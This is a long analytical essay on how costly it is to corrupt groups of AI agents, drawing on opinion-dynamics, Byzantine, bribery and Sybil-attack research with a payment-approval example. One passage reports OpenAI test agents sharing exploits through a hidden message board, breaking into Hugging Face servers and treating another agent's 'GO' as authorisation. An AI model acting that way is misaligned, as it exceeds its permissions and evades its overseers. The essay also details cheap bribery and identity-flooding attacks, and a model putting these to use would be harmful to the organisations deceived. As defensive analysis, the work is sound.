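In the spread model, extra agents help the attacker by providing more targets. They can also help the defender if agents weigh what they hear from several others instead of following a single message. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a model sociologists developed for human opinions. In each round, an agent forms its new view from a weighted average of its original view, its current view and the latest views of the agents it listens to. Abedini and colleagues found that this model closely describes discussions among language-model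 agents.

Their attacker controls an agent that keeps arguing for a false conclusion and never changes its mind. In both their theory and their experiments, one such agent can win over a whole group. They also find that adding honest agents protects the group, as does making agents more attached to their original views or less trusting of a likely attacker.

In a group with one attacker that never changes its view and m honest agents that each listen equally to everyone else, adding honest agents reduces the attacker's influence only if they give some weight to their original views. If that weight is γ and the weight they give to others is s, their views move a fraction s/(s + γm) of the way towards the attacker's in the long run. With γ at 0.1 and s at 0.9, the attacker moves four honest agents 69% of the way, eight honest agents 53% and ninety-eight only 8%. But if γ is zero, the honest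 agents move 100% of the way, however many there are.

An attacker can respond by corrupting more agents. With the same weights, the attacker needs one corrupted agent in a group of nine, or eleven in a group of ninety-nine, to move the honest agents more than halfway. This number grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group, as in the simple argument, but the attacker has to corrupt only about a ninth of the agents directly instead of a majority, because the honest agents then vote the same way.

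This protection applies to persuasion. Abedini and colleagues assume that the attacker can't plant instructions in honest agents and that its agent reasons no better than they do. If one injected message is enough to take over an agent that reads it, having eight honest colleagues doesn't protect that agent. Adding agents is also expensive, and very stubborn agents struggle to agree, so Abedini and colleagues propose that agents adjust their trust in each colleague during the discussion. In their experiments, this limited the attacker's influence while preserving cooperation, even when the attacker adapted to the defense.

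### Can a group survive a malicious majority?

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven language-model agents, six of them malicious, were right 70% to 90% of the time on school mathematics problems, depending on which agents could talk to each other. This seems to contradict the classical rule that a group can tolerate bad members only if they make up less than a third of it.

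Under the rule, a larger number of bad parties always has some way to prevent reliable agreement, but they may not find it. The "malicious" agents in this experiment weren't trying to find one. They were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini, answering ten questions per task that were chosen because weaker models tend to get them wrong. If all six had answered wrongly, at most 14% of the agents' first answers would have been right. But 63% to 71% were right, so the six "malicious" agents gave the correct answer more than half the time.

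The task also matters. In the classical problem, honest parties have no independent way to tell who is right, but an agent can check arithmetic by redoing it, so one agent with a convincing solution can correct six others. Results were much less consistent when the agents judged the safety of requests, where there is no calculation to repeat. The groups were right 90% of the time in some networks but only 10% in a star-shaped network with a malicious agent at the centre.

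Zheng and colleagues also proposed giving more weight to agents that are more confident. In one version, a separate program estimated each agent's confidence from activity inside its model. All six malicious agents now began with wrong answers, yet the group chose the right answer to all ten questions in every network. The method works if the estimates haven't been tampered with and confident agents tend to be right, but an attacker has good reason to make corrupted agents appear confident in wrong answers.

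In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested groups of four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one attacker that always claimed to be 100% confident. Under the confidence-weighting method, which had apparently withstood six malicious agents, the groups got only 35% to 43% of mathematics problems right. The discussion reduced the strong agents' accuracy from about 80% to between 41% and 50%.

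Lee and colleagues propose an alternative in which agents ignore what others claim about themselves. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to a fixed number that it rates below its own, and then reconsiders its answer. With the same attacker, the groups got 79% or 80% of the mathematics problems right, and 73% to 83% of a set of common-sense questions, compared with 17% to 27% under the earlier method. With this checking, three rounds among seven agents take 49 calls to a language model instead of seven.

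Their guarantees require a limit on how many of any agent's neighbours are unreliable, and the method is meant for questions with verifiable answers. Payment decisions are only partly verifiable. An agent can check an invoice against the purchase order, but it can't check whether a supplier's apparently genuine letter about new bank details is forged. Each agent must also read a message to score it, so instructions planted in the message could influence the agent. If the agents share a base model, they may all give the same bad answer a high score.

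### How OpenAI's agents influenced one another

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared an internal service for installing software and discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. They used these messages to share ways of reaching the internet and, later, login details for Hugging Face that they had found exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

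Messages from other agents changed what some agents did. One agent recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI concludes that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents".

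The research organisation METR investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. These figures are approximate because the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse transcripts too long for people to read in full.

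Some of the agents' joint behaviour was probably due to a shared cause rather than to spread, so it would be a mistake to treat the 90% as the chance that one agent corrupts another. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, and many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they had the same reason to cheat. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to influence. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and most never used the board.

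No outsider corrupted the agents, so the incident doesn't show what such an attack would cost, but it does show that contacts between agents can be hard to count in advance. OpenAI had meant these agents to have no contact, which would make R zero, yet a single post could reach hundreds of them. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the software service after an outage in early July, but agents had created another by July 8.

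OpenAI's later tests support the view that ordinary safeguards can help a great deal. When it ran the models with the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products, their tendency to attack outside infrastructure during these tasks fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. These safeguards reduce how many agents misbehave initially. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which is meant to limit how many others the misbehaving agents can recruit.

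## What does it cost to bribe a majority?

An attacker can also bribe the firms that run the agents. Suppose nine firms each run one of the agents that vote on a company's payments, and each would lose $10,000 in future business if a false payment went through. Bribing five of them at $10,000 each costs $50,000. Bribing fifty of ninety-nine such firms costs $500,000, as the simple argument predicts. But the smallest bribe a firm will accept depends on what it expects the other firms to do, so cost independence can fail even if the firms share no software and never communicate. With a cleverly designed offer, an attacker can use those expectations to bribe nine firms for less than the cost of bribing one.

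### The test for blockchains

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem most closely for blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that many computers maintain without a central authority. In Bitcoin, the owners of these computers, called miners, compete to solve a computational puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions to the record and collects a reward. An attacker with a majority of the computing power can rewrite recent blocks, which makes it possible to buy goods with bitcoins, wait for delivery and then erase the payment.

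*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) calls a blockchain safe if the cost of corruption exceeds the profit from corruption. The cost is the least any attacker must spend or lose, and the profit is the most any attacker could gain. By this test, if bribing a majority costs $50,000, the company is safe from a false invoice for $40,000 but not from one for $1 million.

Budish (2018), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, applied the same test to Bitcoin. Miners keep joining until their total spending on each block equals the reward for it. An attacker must outspend them for long enough to overtake the honest record. If this costs α block rewards, net of the rewards the attacker collects, then the reward per block must exceed V/α to deter an attack worth V. Budish puts α at 3.35 for an attacker with 25% more computing power than all the honest miners together, when merchants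 wait six blocks before sending goods. Users would then have to pay miners about 30% of the value of the largest transactions for every transaction, large or small.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can rent ordinary computers. But Bitcoin mining uses specialised chips, which would become worthless if an attack destroyed confidence in the currency. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, estimates that losing this equipment would make an attack about 2,500 times as expensive.

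An attacker could instead bribe miners who already own the equipment. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) restates Budish's argument as a limit on what this would cost. Each miner who helps gives up its rewards during the attack and, if the attack succeeds, all its future mining income. Paying every miner in full for both losses costs (T + v)R, where R is the reward for one block, T is the length of the attack in blocks, and v is the present value of all future mining, counted in block rewards. If v is 158,000, or just over three years of blocks, the total is about a million bitcoins, worth roughly $25 billion when Newman wrote.

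### Paying only for the difference a vote makes

Newman argues that this is far more than the attacker needs to pay. If the attack would succeed without a particular miner, that miner loses its future income whatever it does, and if the attack would fail even with the miner's help, the miner keeps that income. The attacker therefore needs to compensate the miner only for the chance that its choice is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome.

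Suppose each member of a 101-member committee would lose $100 if a proposal passed. Fully compensating a majority of 51 would cost $5,100. But if each member expects its vote to have a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, voting for the proposal costs it only $1 on average, so about $51 is enough to bribe the majority.

A briber who is known to have bought a bare majority can't get this low price. If exactly 51 members take bribes and the other 50 are certain to vote no, every bribed member is pivotal and should demand the full $100. The briber can avoid this by offering all 101 members $1 each, which still costs only $101.

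A member's chance of being pivotal depends on what it expects the others to do. In the table, each member would lose $100. In the first row, the briber fully compensates a bare majority. In the other rows, the briber pays every member its expected loss, and members believe that the others decide independently.

| What each member expects | 9 members | 99 members |
|---|---|---|
| Its own vote is certain to be pivotal | $500 | $5,000 |
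| Each other member has a 50% chance of accepting | $246 | $796 |
| Each other member has a 90% chance of accepting | $4 | Almost nothing |

If members think each of the others is equally likely to accept or refuse, a group eleven times as large costs only about three times as much to bribe. If they expect most of the others to accept, the larger group costs less to bribe than the smaller one. A briber therefore gains by persuading members that the result is already decided. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* reports that the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury.

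The effect is stronger in mining, because having more miners also divides the future income into smaller shares. With n equal miners, each holds 1/n of that income, and Newman expects each miner's chance of being pivotal to be about 1/n too. Each miner then needs vR/n² to compensate for the risk to its future income, and all n together need vR/n. In general, the attacker's total cost falls from (T + v)R to (T + f × v)R, where f is the largest chance of being pivotal among the miners the attacker needs. Dividing the same computing power among ten times as many miners cuts the f × v × R part of this cost to a tenth.

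Newman also designs an attack in which the bribe changes from block to block. The attacker's version of the record races against the honest one, and the bribe is large only when a single block could decide the race. In one example, miners with 60% of the computing power are open to bribes, none of them holds more than 5%, and the attacker wants to rewrite the last 150 blocks, or about a day of transactions. The attack almost always succeeds, at an expected cost of about $310 million, roughly an eightieth of full compensation. But if the race went badly, the attacker might have to pay up to $60 billion, more than twice full compensation, and miners would have to believe the attacker could pay it.

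The result also assumes that miners care only about their income, that a failed attack does no lasting damage to that income, and that the attacker can check who took part. Miners could defeat the scheme by cooperating. In one of Newman's examples, two miners who each held 15% of the computing power could stop the attack together. But many miners join pools, and a pool's manager may keep only 1% of its profits. Such a manager has much less to lose than the miners, and may direct the whole pool's computing power for a correspondingly small bribe.

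### Promises that cost almost nothing to keep

A briber who relies on expectations takes a risk, because a firm that believes exactly four others have accepted will still want full compensation. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how an outsider can remove this risk by rewarding pivotal votes differently from other votes.

Suppose the fraudster promises each of the nine firms $1 for approving the invoice, plus $10,000 if its approval is pivotal. If more or fewer than four of the other firms approve, this firm's vote doesn't change the outcome, so it gains a dollar by approving. If exactly four approve, its approval lets the payment through and it loses $10,000, but the bribe covers the loss and adds a dollar. Approving is better in every case, so all nine firms approve. No single vote is then pivotal, and the fraudster pays $9.

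A firm deciding alone would always be pivotal, so it would want at least $10,000. The group of nine is over a thousand times cheaper to bribe. The firms lose $90,000 between them, but discussing the offer doesn't help, because each firm would still gain by breaking a promise to refuse.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a related scheme and credits it to Andrew Miller. The scheme targets systems that decide facts by vote and pay a reward, P, to everyone who agrees with the majority. If voters expect one another to be truthful, each earns P by telling the truth. The attacker promises slightly more than P to anyone who votes for a false answer, but only if that answer loses.

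| A voter's choice | Payoff if most others vote for the truth | Payoff if most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | P | 0 |
| The false answer, without the bribe | 0 | P |
| The false answer, with the bribe | P + ε | P |

Here ε is a small extra payment. With the bribe on offer, a voter earns more by voting for the false answer, whatever the others do. If everyone votes for it, it wins and the attacker owes nothing.

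Both schemes work only if the voters believe they will be paid. The fraudster who expects to pay $9 must be able to pay $50,005 if exactly five firms approve. Buterin suggests that an attacker could convince voters with a contract that a blockchain enforces automatically, a trusted escrow provider or a good reputation.

The payer must also be able to see individual votes. If votes are secret, the fraudster can pay only for the overall result, and Dal Bó calculates that securing it requires fully compensating a majority, which costs $50,000 for the nine firms. The cost is the same if the fraudster can see the votes but must offer a fixed price for each approval, pivotal or not. Newman's figures are lower because they depend on what miners expect, whereas Dal Bó requires approval to be each member's best choice whatever the others do.

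A unanimity rule makes every approval pivotal, so the fraudster would have to pay all nine firms in full, a total of $90,000. Members don't need to use this rule all the time. Dal Bó proves that free bribery becomes impossible if they can first vote in secret on whether to switch to unanimity for the decision at hand. Members could also sign enforceable contracts that fine anyone who votes for the briber's proposal.

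Bitcoin has survived even though its miners are vulnerable to a version of Buterin's attack. Buterin suggests that enough participants may act from motives other than money to leave attackers unsure they would succeed.

### Making each wrong vote costly

These offers are cheap because each firm suffers the same loss from a false payment however it votes. A penalty for the wrong vote itself would make them more expensive. Suppose approving a false invoice costs a firm $1,000 in fines or reputation, even when its vote isn't pivotal. The fraudster must then pay at least that much for each approval. The cheapest plan is to win six of the nine firms, one more than a majority requires, so that no firm is pivotal. This costs about $6,000. With ninety-nine firms, the fraudster needs fifty-one, for about $51,000. The cost therefore grows with the number of agents, as in the simple argument.

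Public voting makes such penalties possible, but it also lets a briber check how members voted. Dal Bó therefore recommends secret voting where members care mainly about the result, as in general elections, and public voting where they answer to others for their own votes, as in legislatures.

Many newer blockchains build in a penalty called slashing. Participants in Ethereum lock up money, called their stake, and the system destroys the stake of anyone who provably signs two conflicting records. Deb and colleagues calculate that bribery costs almost nothing if an attack merely lowers the currency's price, because honest and dishonest participants suffer alike. With slashing, it costs a third of the total stake, because participants holding that share must sign both records. Newman agrees that slashing brings the cost close to full compensation.

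Slashing doesn't deter every attack. Budish notes that attackers with two thirds of the stake can withdraw their money before the system punishes them. Stopping transactions is also much cheaper than falsifying them, because Ethereum penalises silent participants slowly in case they have only lost their connection. Budish calculates that halting Ethereum for a day would cost 0.09% of the honest participants' total stake, and halting it for two weeks about 21%.

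*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) looks for equilibria, where nobody gains by changing course alone. If the attacker pays only when the attack succeeds, everyone being honest is an equilibrium, and so is everyone accepting the bribe. If the attacker pays for taking part, whether or not the attack succeeds, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Slashing can restore it, but the equilibrium in which everyone accepts may remain. The more an attack would damage the currency, the less it costs to keep participants in that equilibrium, because their deposits are in the same currency and would lose their value anyway.

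Dividing deposits among separate pools can also lower the cost of an attack. Nag, Bodani and Kumar (2025), in *Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols*, show that if corrupting any one pool is enough, the attacker needs to corrupt only the weakest. If corrupting a pool requires a third of its stake, an attack costs $30 million when there is a single pool of $90 million, but $10 million when the same deposits are split into three pools of $30 million.

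### Can the cost grow with the square of the number?

Chainlink supplies blockchains with outside facts, such as asset prices, from networks of separately run computers called nodes. Its 2021 white paper proposes a scheme in which the cost of bribing these nodes would grow much faster than their number.

Each of n nodes deposits an amount d and reports a value. Any node that thinks the combined result is wrong can raise an alert, which sends the question to a second, more trusted group. If this group finds the result false, the nodes that reported it lose their deposits. All the lost deposits go to the alerting node that comes first in a random priority order.

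A false result requires a majority of the nodes, so this prize is more than dn/2. If the first node in the order stays silent, the next can claim the prize, and so on, so the briber must offer every node more than dn/2 to keep quiet. The total is more than dn²/2. If 100 nodes each deposit $20,000, they put up $2 million between them, but a briber would need over $100 million. With 300 nodes, the briber would need over $900 million. If the alerting nodes shared the prize, each could expect only about $20,000, and bribing 100 nodes would cost about $2 million.

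If the nine firms adopted this scheme with deposits of $10,000 each, the prize would be at least $50,000 and silencing all nine would cost $450,000. With ninety-nine firms, eleven times as many, the cost would be 110 times as high, at $49.5 million. The fraudster can win the vote with a bare majority, but the result stands only if every firm stays silent, so a single honest firm can defeat the attack.

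This growth depends on separate ownership. If ten firms each run ten of the 100 nodes, the briber has to silence ten owners instead of 100, and the cost falls from $100 million to about $10 million. The same happens if one party poses as many owners. The white paper allows for an attacker who already controls some of the nodes, as long as their share is clearly below half. If the attacker controls 40 of the 100, silencing the other 60 costs about $60 million.

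The calculation also assumes that the briber can offer rewards but can't impose fines. Suppose all 100 nodes could sign a contract that took effect only once everyone had signed. Each node would receive a small payment, and any node that raised an alert would owe a fine larger than the prize. A node would gain nothing by refusing to sign, because the attack would not go ahead, so a small payment might be enough. Each node would have to deposit about $1 million as security, but the automatic contracts that make a briber's promises credible could also hold the deposits. The white paper acknowledges that almost all schemes like its own break down when participants collude.

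The second group must also be honest, and the white paper assumes that nobody can corrupt it. Dekker, Ersoy and Erkin, in *Mitigating game theoretic vulnerabilities in Chainlink*, find that if the second group is honest, a node does best by reporting honestly unless the bribe exceeds roughly the sum of the deposits the node could win. If the second group is dishonest, the incentives reverse and honest nodes lose their deposits. Users can't tell whether the second group is honest, because its members have only their future earnings to lose, and outsiders don't know how much those are worth. An attacker would target whichever group is cheaper to bribe. If the second group had 15 members who would each accept $1 million, a majority of eight would cost $8 million, far less than silencing the 100 nodes.

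Chainlink's overview of the scheme proposes a second group of hundreds, and eventually thousands, of organisations that use its data and would suffer if a false report stood. But if one did stand, each member would suffer that loss however it had voted, so a briber could use Dal Bó's offer against them. Their votes would be public, and a false vote might damage a member's reputation, so the briber would have to pay at least enough for each vote to cover that damage. Dekker and colleagues propose making members of the second group lock up money as well, and letting the network's other participants restart it without the holdings of dishonest members.

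The white paper described the design as preliminary. In December 2022, Chainlink launched a trial version of staking, limited to 25 million of its own tokens. The trial rewarded valid alerts about one price feed, but it isn't evidence that Chainlink ever adopted the concentrated prize that the squared cost depends on.

### Bribing AI agents and their operators

These models all describe people or firms that respond to money. An AI agent usually owns nothing, so the obvious target for a bribe is whoever can redirect it, such as the firm that operates it. The results then still apply, except that the briber pays for each operator rather than each agent. An employee with access to the agent may be cheaper to bribe than the firm because, like the manager of a mining pool, the employee bears little of the resulting loss.

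It is less clear whether a bribe could sway the agent itself. An agent instructed to maximise its owner's income might accept a payment to its owner. One that had learned to refuse bribes would resemble the miners in Newman's model who stay honest at any price. None of these bribery papers tested language models. If all nine agents share a base model, they may all accept or all refuse, and adding copies would then make little difference.

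Copies of one model might also judge their influence differently from firms. A firm can treat the other eight votes as fixed, but an agent that knows the others are copies of itself may expect them to choose as it does. It would then compare nine approvals with nine refusals, and a dollar would not make up for a loss of $10,000. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to use this kind of reasoning to cooperate against people, but here it would protect the company by removing the discount on large groups. It is an open question whether current agents reason this way about bribes.

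Operators can often prove how their agents voted because the software keeps logs, so a briber can easily pay per vote. To get the protection of a secret ballot, a company would have to keep operators from seeing their agents' votes, or at least from proving them to anyone else.

The remedy with the most direct support is a deposit from each operator, which *SoK* proposes for evaluators of AI agents' work. But deposits are harder to use for judgements than for blockchain records. Ethereum can take a participant's stake because two conflicting signatures prove misconduct. A false approval doesn't prove misconduct, because honest agents also make mistakes. If an honest agent wrongly approves 1% of invoices and each mistake costs its operator a $10,000 deposit, the operator loses an average of $100 per invoice and will charge at least that much. A smaller deposit would make the service cheaper,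 but it would also lower the bribe a fraudster has to pay.

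## What if the attacker can add agents of its own?

If anyone can join a vote, an attacker can register new agents instead of corrupting the existing ones. If the company opens its payment vote to any agent that signs up, a fraudster who registers ten agents can outvote the nine honest ones, even if those nine run on unrelated base models and belong to firms that refuse every bribe.

An attacker who adds g agents to N honest ones holds a share g/(N + g) of the vote. To reach a share s, they need to add sN/(1 − s) agents. Against 100 honest agents, the attacker needs 50 agents for a third of the vote, 100 for half and 200 for two thirds. A third of the vote is enough to break the classical guarantee against Byzantine parties.

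An attacker who adds agents needs more of them to reach a given share of the vote than one who corrupts existing agents, because each new agent also enlarges the group. But the attacker pays only to register each new agent and has no protection to overcome. Suppose there are 100 honest agents, and corrupting one costs $1,000 while registering a new one costs $1. Half the vote then costs $50,000 by corruption and $100 by registration. The registration cost still doubles when the number of honest agents doubles, as the simple argument predicts, but protecting the honest agents better doesn't raise it. And if any five approvals release a payment, five new agents are enough, however many honest ones there are.

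### Why an open system can't count its members

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, introduced the term. It considers a network whose members know one another only through messages. One party can pose as several in such a network unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. The only exceptions require conditions that Douceur thinks are unrealistic for any large system.

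Without an authority to verify identities, members can prove they are separate only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving many computational puzzles at once. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can therefore pass as 50 members. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of members by solving one puzzle after another under new names.

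Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker who has five accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest member can present a different identity to each group of five. With 100 honest members, that yields 20 accepted identities.

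Without an authority, members could prevent all this only if they had nearly equal resources, tested every identity at the same moment, and required more vouchers for an identity than there are bad members in the whole system.

The authority doesn't have to issue certificates. A system that counts network addresses, for example, relies on the organisations that allocate them, and Douceur warns that an unrelated change in how they allocate addresses can undermine the system's security. The authority also needs a way to tell people apart. Levine, Shields and Margolin (2006), in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, note that Douceur offers no method for this, and that in practice it takes manual or in-person checks, which may be expensive in a large system.

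Some systems avoid the problem by not counting identities. In Bitcoin, influence depends on computing power, so a miner gains nothing by splitting the same machines among a thousand accounts. A payment vote could similarly weight each agent by the money behind it, but one rich participant could then outweigh many independent judgements.

### What an extra identity costs

Many open systems instead require something costly for each identity, such as a phone number or a network address. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) points out that one such resource can often support several identities, so an attacker may pay less for each than the designers intended. In the paper's basic model, a resource costs K and supports up to m identities, and each identity costs c more. An attacker who wants g identities pays K × ⌈g/m⌉ + gc, where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up. If each identity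 needed its own resource, the cost would be g(K + c).

Suppose the attacker adds 50 agents to win a third of the vote against 100 honest ones. If each resource costs $10 (K) and supports five identities (m), and each identity costs another $1 (c), the attacker pays $100 for ten resources and $50 for the identities, a total of $150. With a separate resource for each identity, the total would be $550, so a designer who assumed that figure would overestimate the cost of the attack by a factor of 3.7. In this model, the factor for the whole attack can never exceed m, but the factor for a single extra identity can. When a resource has room to spare, the next identity costs $1 instead of $11.

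The cost still grows with the number of identities, since 100 of them would cost $300. But it grows very slowly if c is tiny and one resource can support any number of identities. In that case, with c at one cent, 50 identities would cost $10.50 and 5,000 would cost $60.

Maleki and colleagues apply the model to phone-verified Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014. A code that verified one account cost 14 cents, while a SIM card that could verify at least five cost between 14 and 42 cents. Sixty accounts would have cost $8.74 with separate codes but only $2.02 to $5.38 with shared SIM cards, so pricing each account separately overstated the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Market prices are consistent with sharing, since the cheapest verified accounts sold for 8.5 cents, less than the 14.6 cents it cost to set up one account alone. With recent code prices from the US and UK but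 the old SIM prices, the factor ranges from 1.2 to 4.3.

Their other case is Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing traffic through servers called relays. Tor limits the number of relays at each network address, to make attackers pay for more addresses. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to four and then to eight. Some relays also act as directories for hidden websites, and 2,814 relays did so before the change. An attacker who wanted a quarter of the directory positions would have needed 938 relays, which took 469 addresses with a limit of two and 118 with a limit of eight.

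Maleki and colleagues calculate that the change cut the cost of this attack by 8% to 72%, depending on how the price of an address compares with the cost of running a relay. If an address costs five times as much, the cut is 54%. These figures assume that the number of honest relays stayed the same, but the number of directories later rose by about half, so an attacker needs more relays. With that growth, the attack is still 28% cheaper than before if an address costs five times as much as a relay, but 16% more expensive if they cost the same.

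Maleki and colleagues propose removing the attacker's saving by capping the number of identities that one resource supports. The cap has to be below the number at which sharing starts to save money. A 42-cent SIM card cost as much as three codes, so sharing it saved money only from the fourth account, and a cap of three would have removed the saving. The $150 example has only one type of resource, and sharing it saves money from the second identity, so the cap must be one, which restores the cost to $550. A cap of two would raise it only to $300.

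A cap doesn't raise the price for someone who needs one account, whereas a higher price for codes would have charged honest users more without affecting an attacker who used 42-cent SIM cards. But a cap inconveniences honest people who need several accounts, and it works only if the system can tell which identities share a resource. Even when it works, it only restores the intended price, and $550 won't deter a fraudster with a $1 million invoice.

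### Agents that cost almost nothing to copy

An attacker can add AI agents by copying one, without having to buy a phone number for each as with phone-verified accounts. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for a knowledge base that agents maintain together, limits each new identity's influence. It concedes that this limit may not help when an attacker can create thousands of agents at almost no cost. It also recommends limiting the rate of registration, charging each operator and watching for suspicious patterns of behaviour.

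Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had no such limit on registration. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding a Moltbook database that listed 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 human owners, about 88 agents per owner. If Moltbook had held a vote among its agents, a newcomer could have controlled a third of the votes by registering 750,000 agents. With one vote per owner, the newcomer would have had one vote in about 17,000.

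The fraudster's agents may cost less to run than honest ones because they only have to approve an invoice, while an honest agent has to read and check it. They may not even need a language model. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz, who found that Moltbook had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

Giving more weight to agents with good reputations helps only if reputations are hard to fake. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that registers many identities and has them praise one another until they look like a well-reviewed business. They found no reputation system in use that meets the requirements for resisting this. *Deliberative Curation* makes each identity earn its standing through useful work that others review, so adding identities should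 take more work. However, a capable AI agent may be able to do that work easily.

### Tying agents to people

A system can also count owners instead of agents. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes that every agent belong to a verified legal entity, so creating a new identity has a real-world cost. Reid and colleagues suggest combining such a link with proof of personhood, a credential each person can obtain only once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cautions that linking agents to people requires collecting information about users, which may make it unsuitable for some purposes.

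*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to AI agents, because an agent has no body to check and anyone can duplicate its abilities. This is a good objection to treating each agent as a person, but not to verifying the people behind the agents. If each verified person gets one vote, running more copies of an agent doesn't give that person more votes. In the model from *Identity Amortization*, this rule makes the person the resource and sets the cap at one.

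The attacker then has to find people who will lend their names. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) contrasts recruiting human proxies, which is slow, with copying agents, which takes only computing power. If each proxy wanted $200, 50 votes would cost $10,000. But if companies also count as owners, an extra vote may cost only as much as registering another company.

Otsuka and colleagues also warn that hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same credential at once. A voting system can reject duplicates within a single vote, but a reputation system may count the copies' activity as the work of one unusually busy agent. Tying a credential to a particular machine with secure hardware makes copying more expensive, but an attacker can replicate the setup on other machines.

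These schemes do not yet cover most agents. Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer of agent identities, and nobody can compel people who run their own agents to obtain an identity. *Toward Web 4.0* finds that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. The company with nine payment agents can avoid the problem by choosing the voters itself, which makes it the central authority that Douceur's result requires. Open marketplaces and public networks can't choose their voters without becoming less open.

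### Different owners are not different protections

Proof that 50 agents have 50 different owners stops one fraudster from posing as 50 voters, but the owners may all still use the same base model.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity scheme in which one part of an agent's identity links it to a human owner and another contains a fingerprint computed from its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two agents from the same release have the same fingerprint even if they belong to different people, so a company could see that nine owners all rely on one model.

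Different fingerprints are weaker evidence, because even slight retraining changes a model's weights and therefore its fingerprint. An attack that works on the original may still work on the retrained model, and some attacks transfer between models from different developers. An identity check also can't show that an agent is still acting for its owner. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent's credentials remain valid after a prompt injection has taken it over.

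A similar problem arises with evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, asks when another agent's report adds information. Suppose half of all invoices are genuine, and two agents that are each right 70% of the time both call an invoice genuine. The chance that it is genuine is 84.5% if they judged it independently, but stays at 70% if one copied the other. The reports are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the reports can always give the right answer.

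Bara also had a small language model estimate fictional companies' revenues from short documents. A formula that treated the reports as independent then calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document. With 16 reports on 16 different documents, it contained it 93% of the time. Repeated reports on one document had made the range far narrower without making the estimate much more accurate.

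Records of where each report came from can reveal a shared source, but Bara points out that they can't rule out one that nobody recorded. Similarly, agents with different owners, models and keys may still share a weakness in their protections. A company can look for one by taking attacks that fool one agent and trying them on the others. An attack that works on several agents shows that their protections are not distinct, but even if none does, a better attack might still succeed.

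## What if the agents share an owner, a supplier or a component?

Nine payment agents with different owners, base models and keys may still run on one company's cloud, read invoices that one supplier's software has turned into text, and look up bank details in one database. Some program also has to count their votes. A fraudster who controls that program can release a payment that all nine agents rejected. Changing the bank details in the database doesn't require corrupting an agent either, because honest agents will see that the false invoice matches the record and approve it.

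Suppose an attacker needs to control k agents, and corrupting a shared part costs H and gives control of s agents. Using this route, the attacker pays H plus the cost of corrupting k − s others. If s is at least k, or if the shared part decides the outcome directly, the attacker pays only H. The attack costs as much as the cheapest route, so its cost cannot exceed that of corrupting a shared part that settles the outcome by itself.

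Suppose it costs $10,000 to corrupt one payment agent, $15,000 to break into a hosting platform that runs four in every nine agents, and $30,000 to corrupt the counting program.

| Route | 9 agents | 99 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a majority one by one | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Break into the platform, then corrupt the rest of a majority | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Corrupt the counting program | $30,000 | $30,000 |

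With nine agents, the fraudster breaks into the platform and corrupts one more agent for a total of $25,000, half the simple argument's estimate. With ninety-nine, the cheapest target is the counting program, which costs $30,000 to corrupt. That is only $5,000 more for eleven times as many agents, and adding further agents wouldn't raise the cost. Protecting the counting program better would raise it. If that program cost $60,000 to corrupt, corrupting the group of ninety-nine would also cost $60,000.

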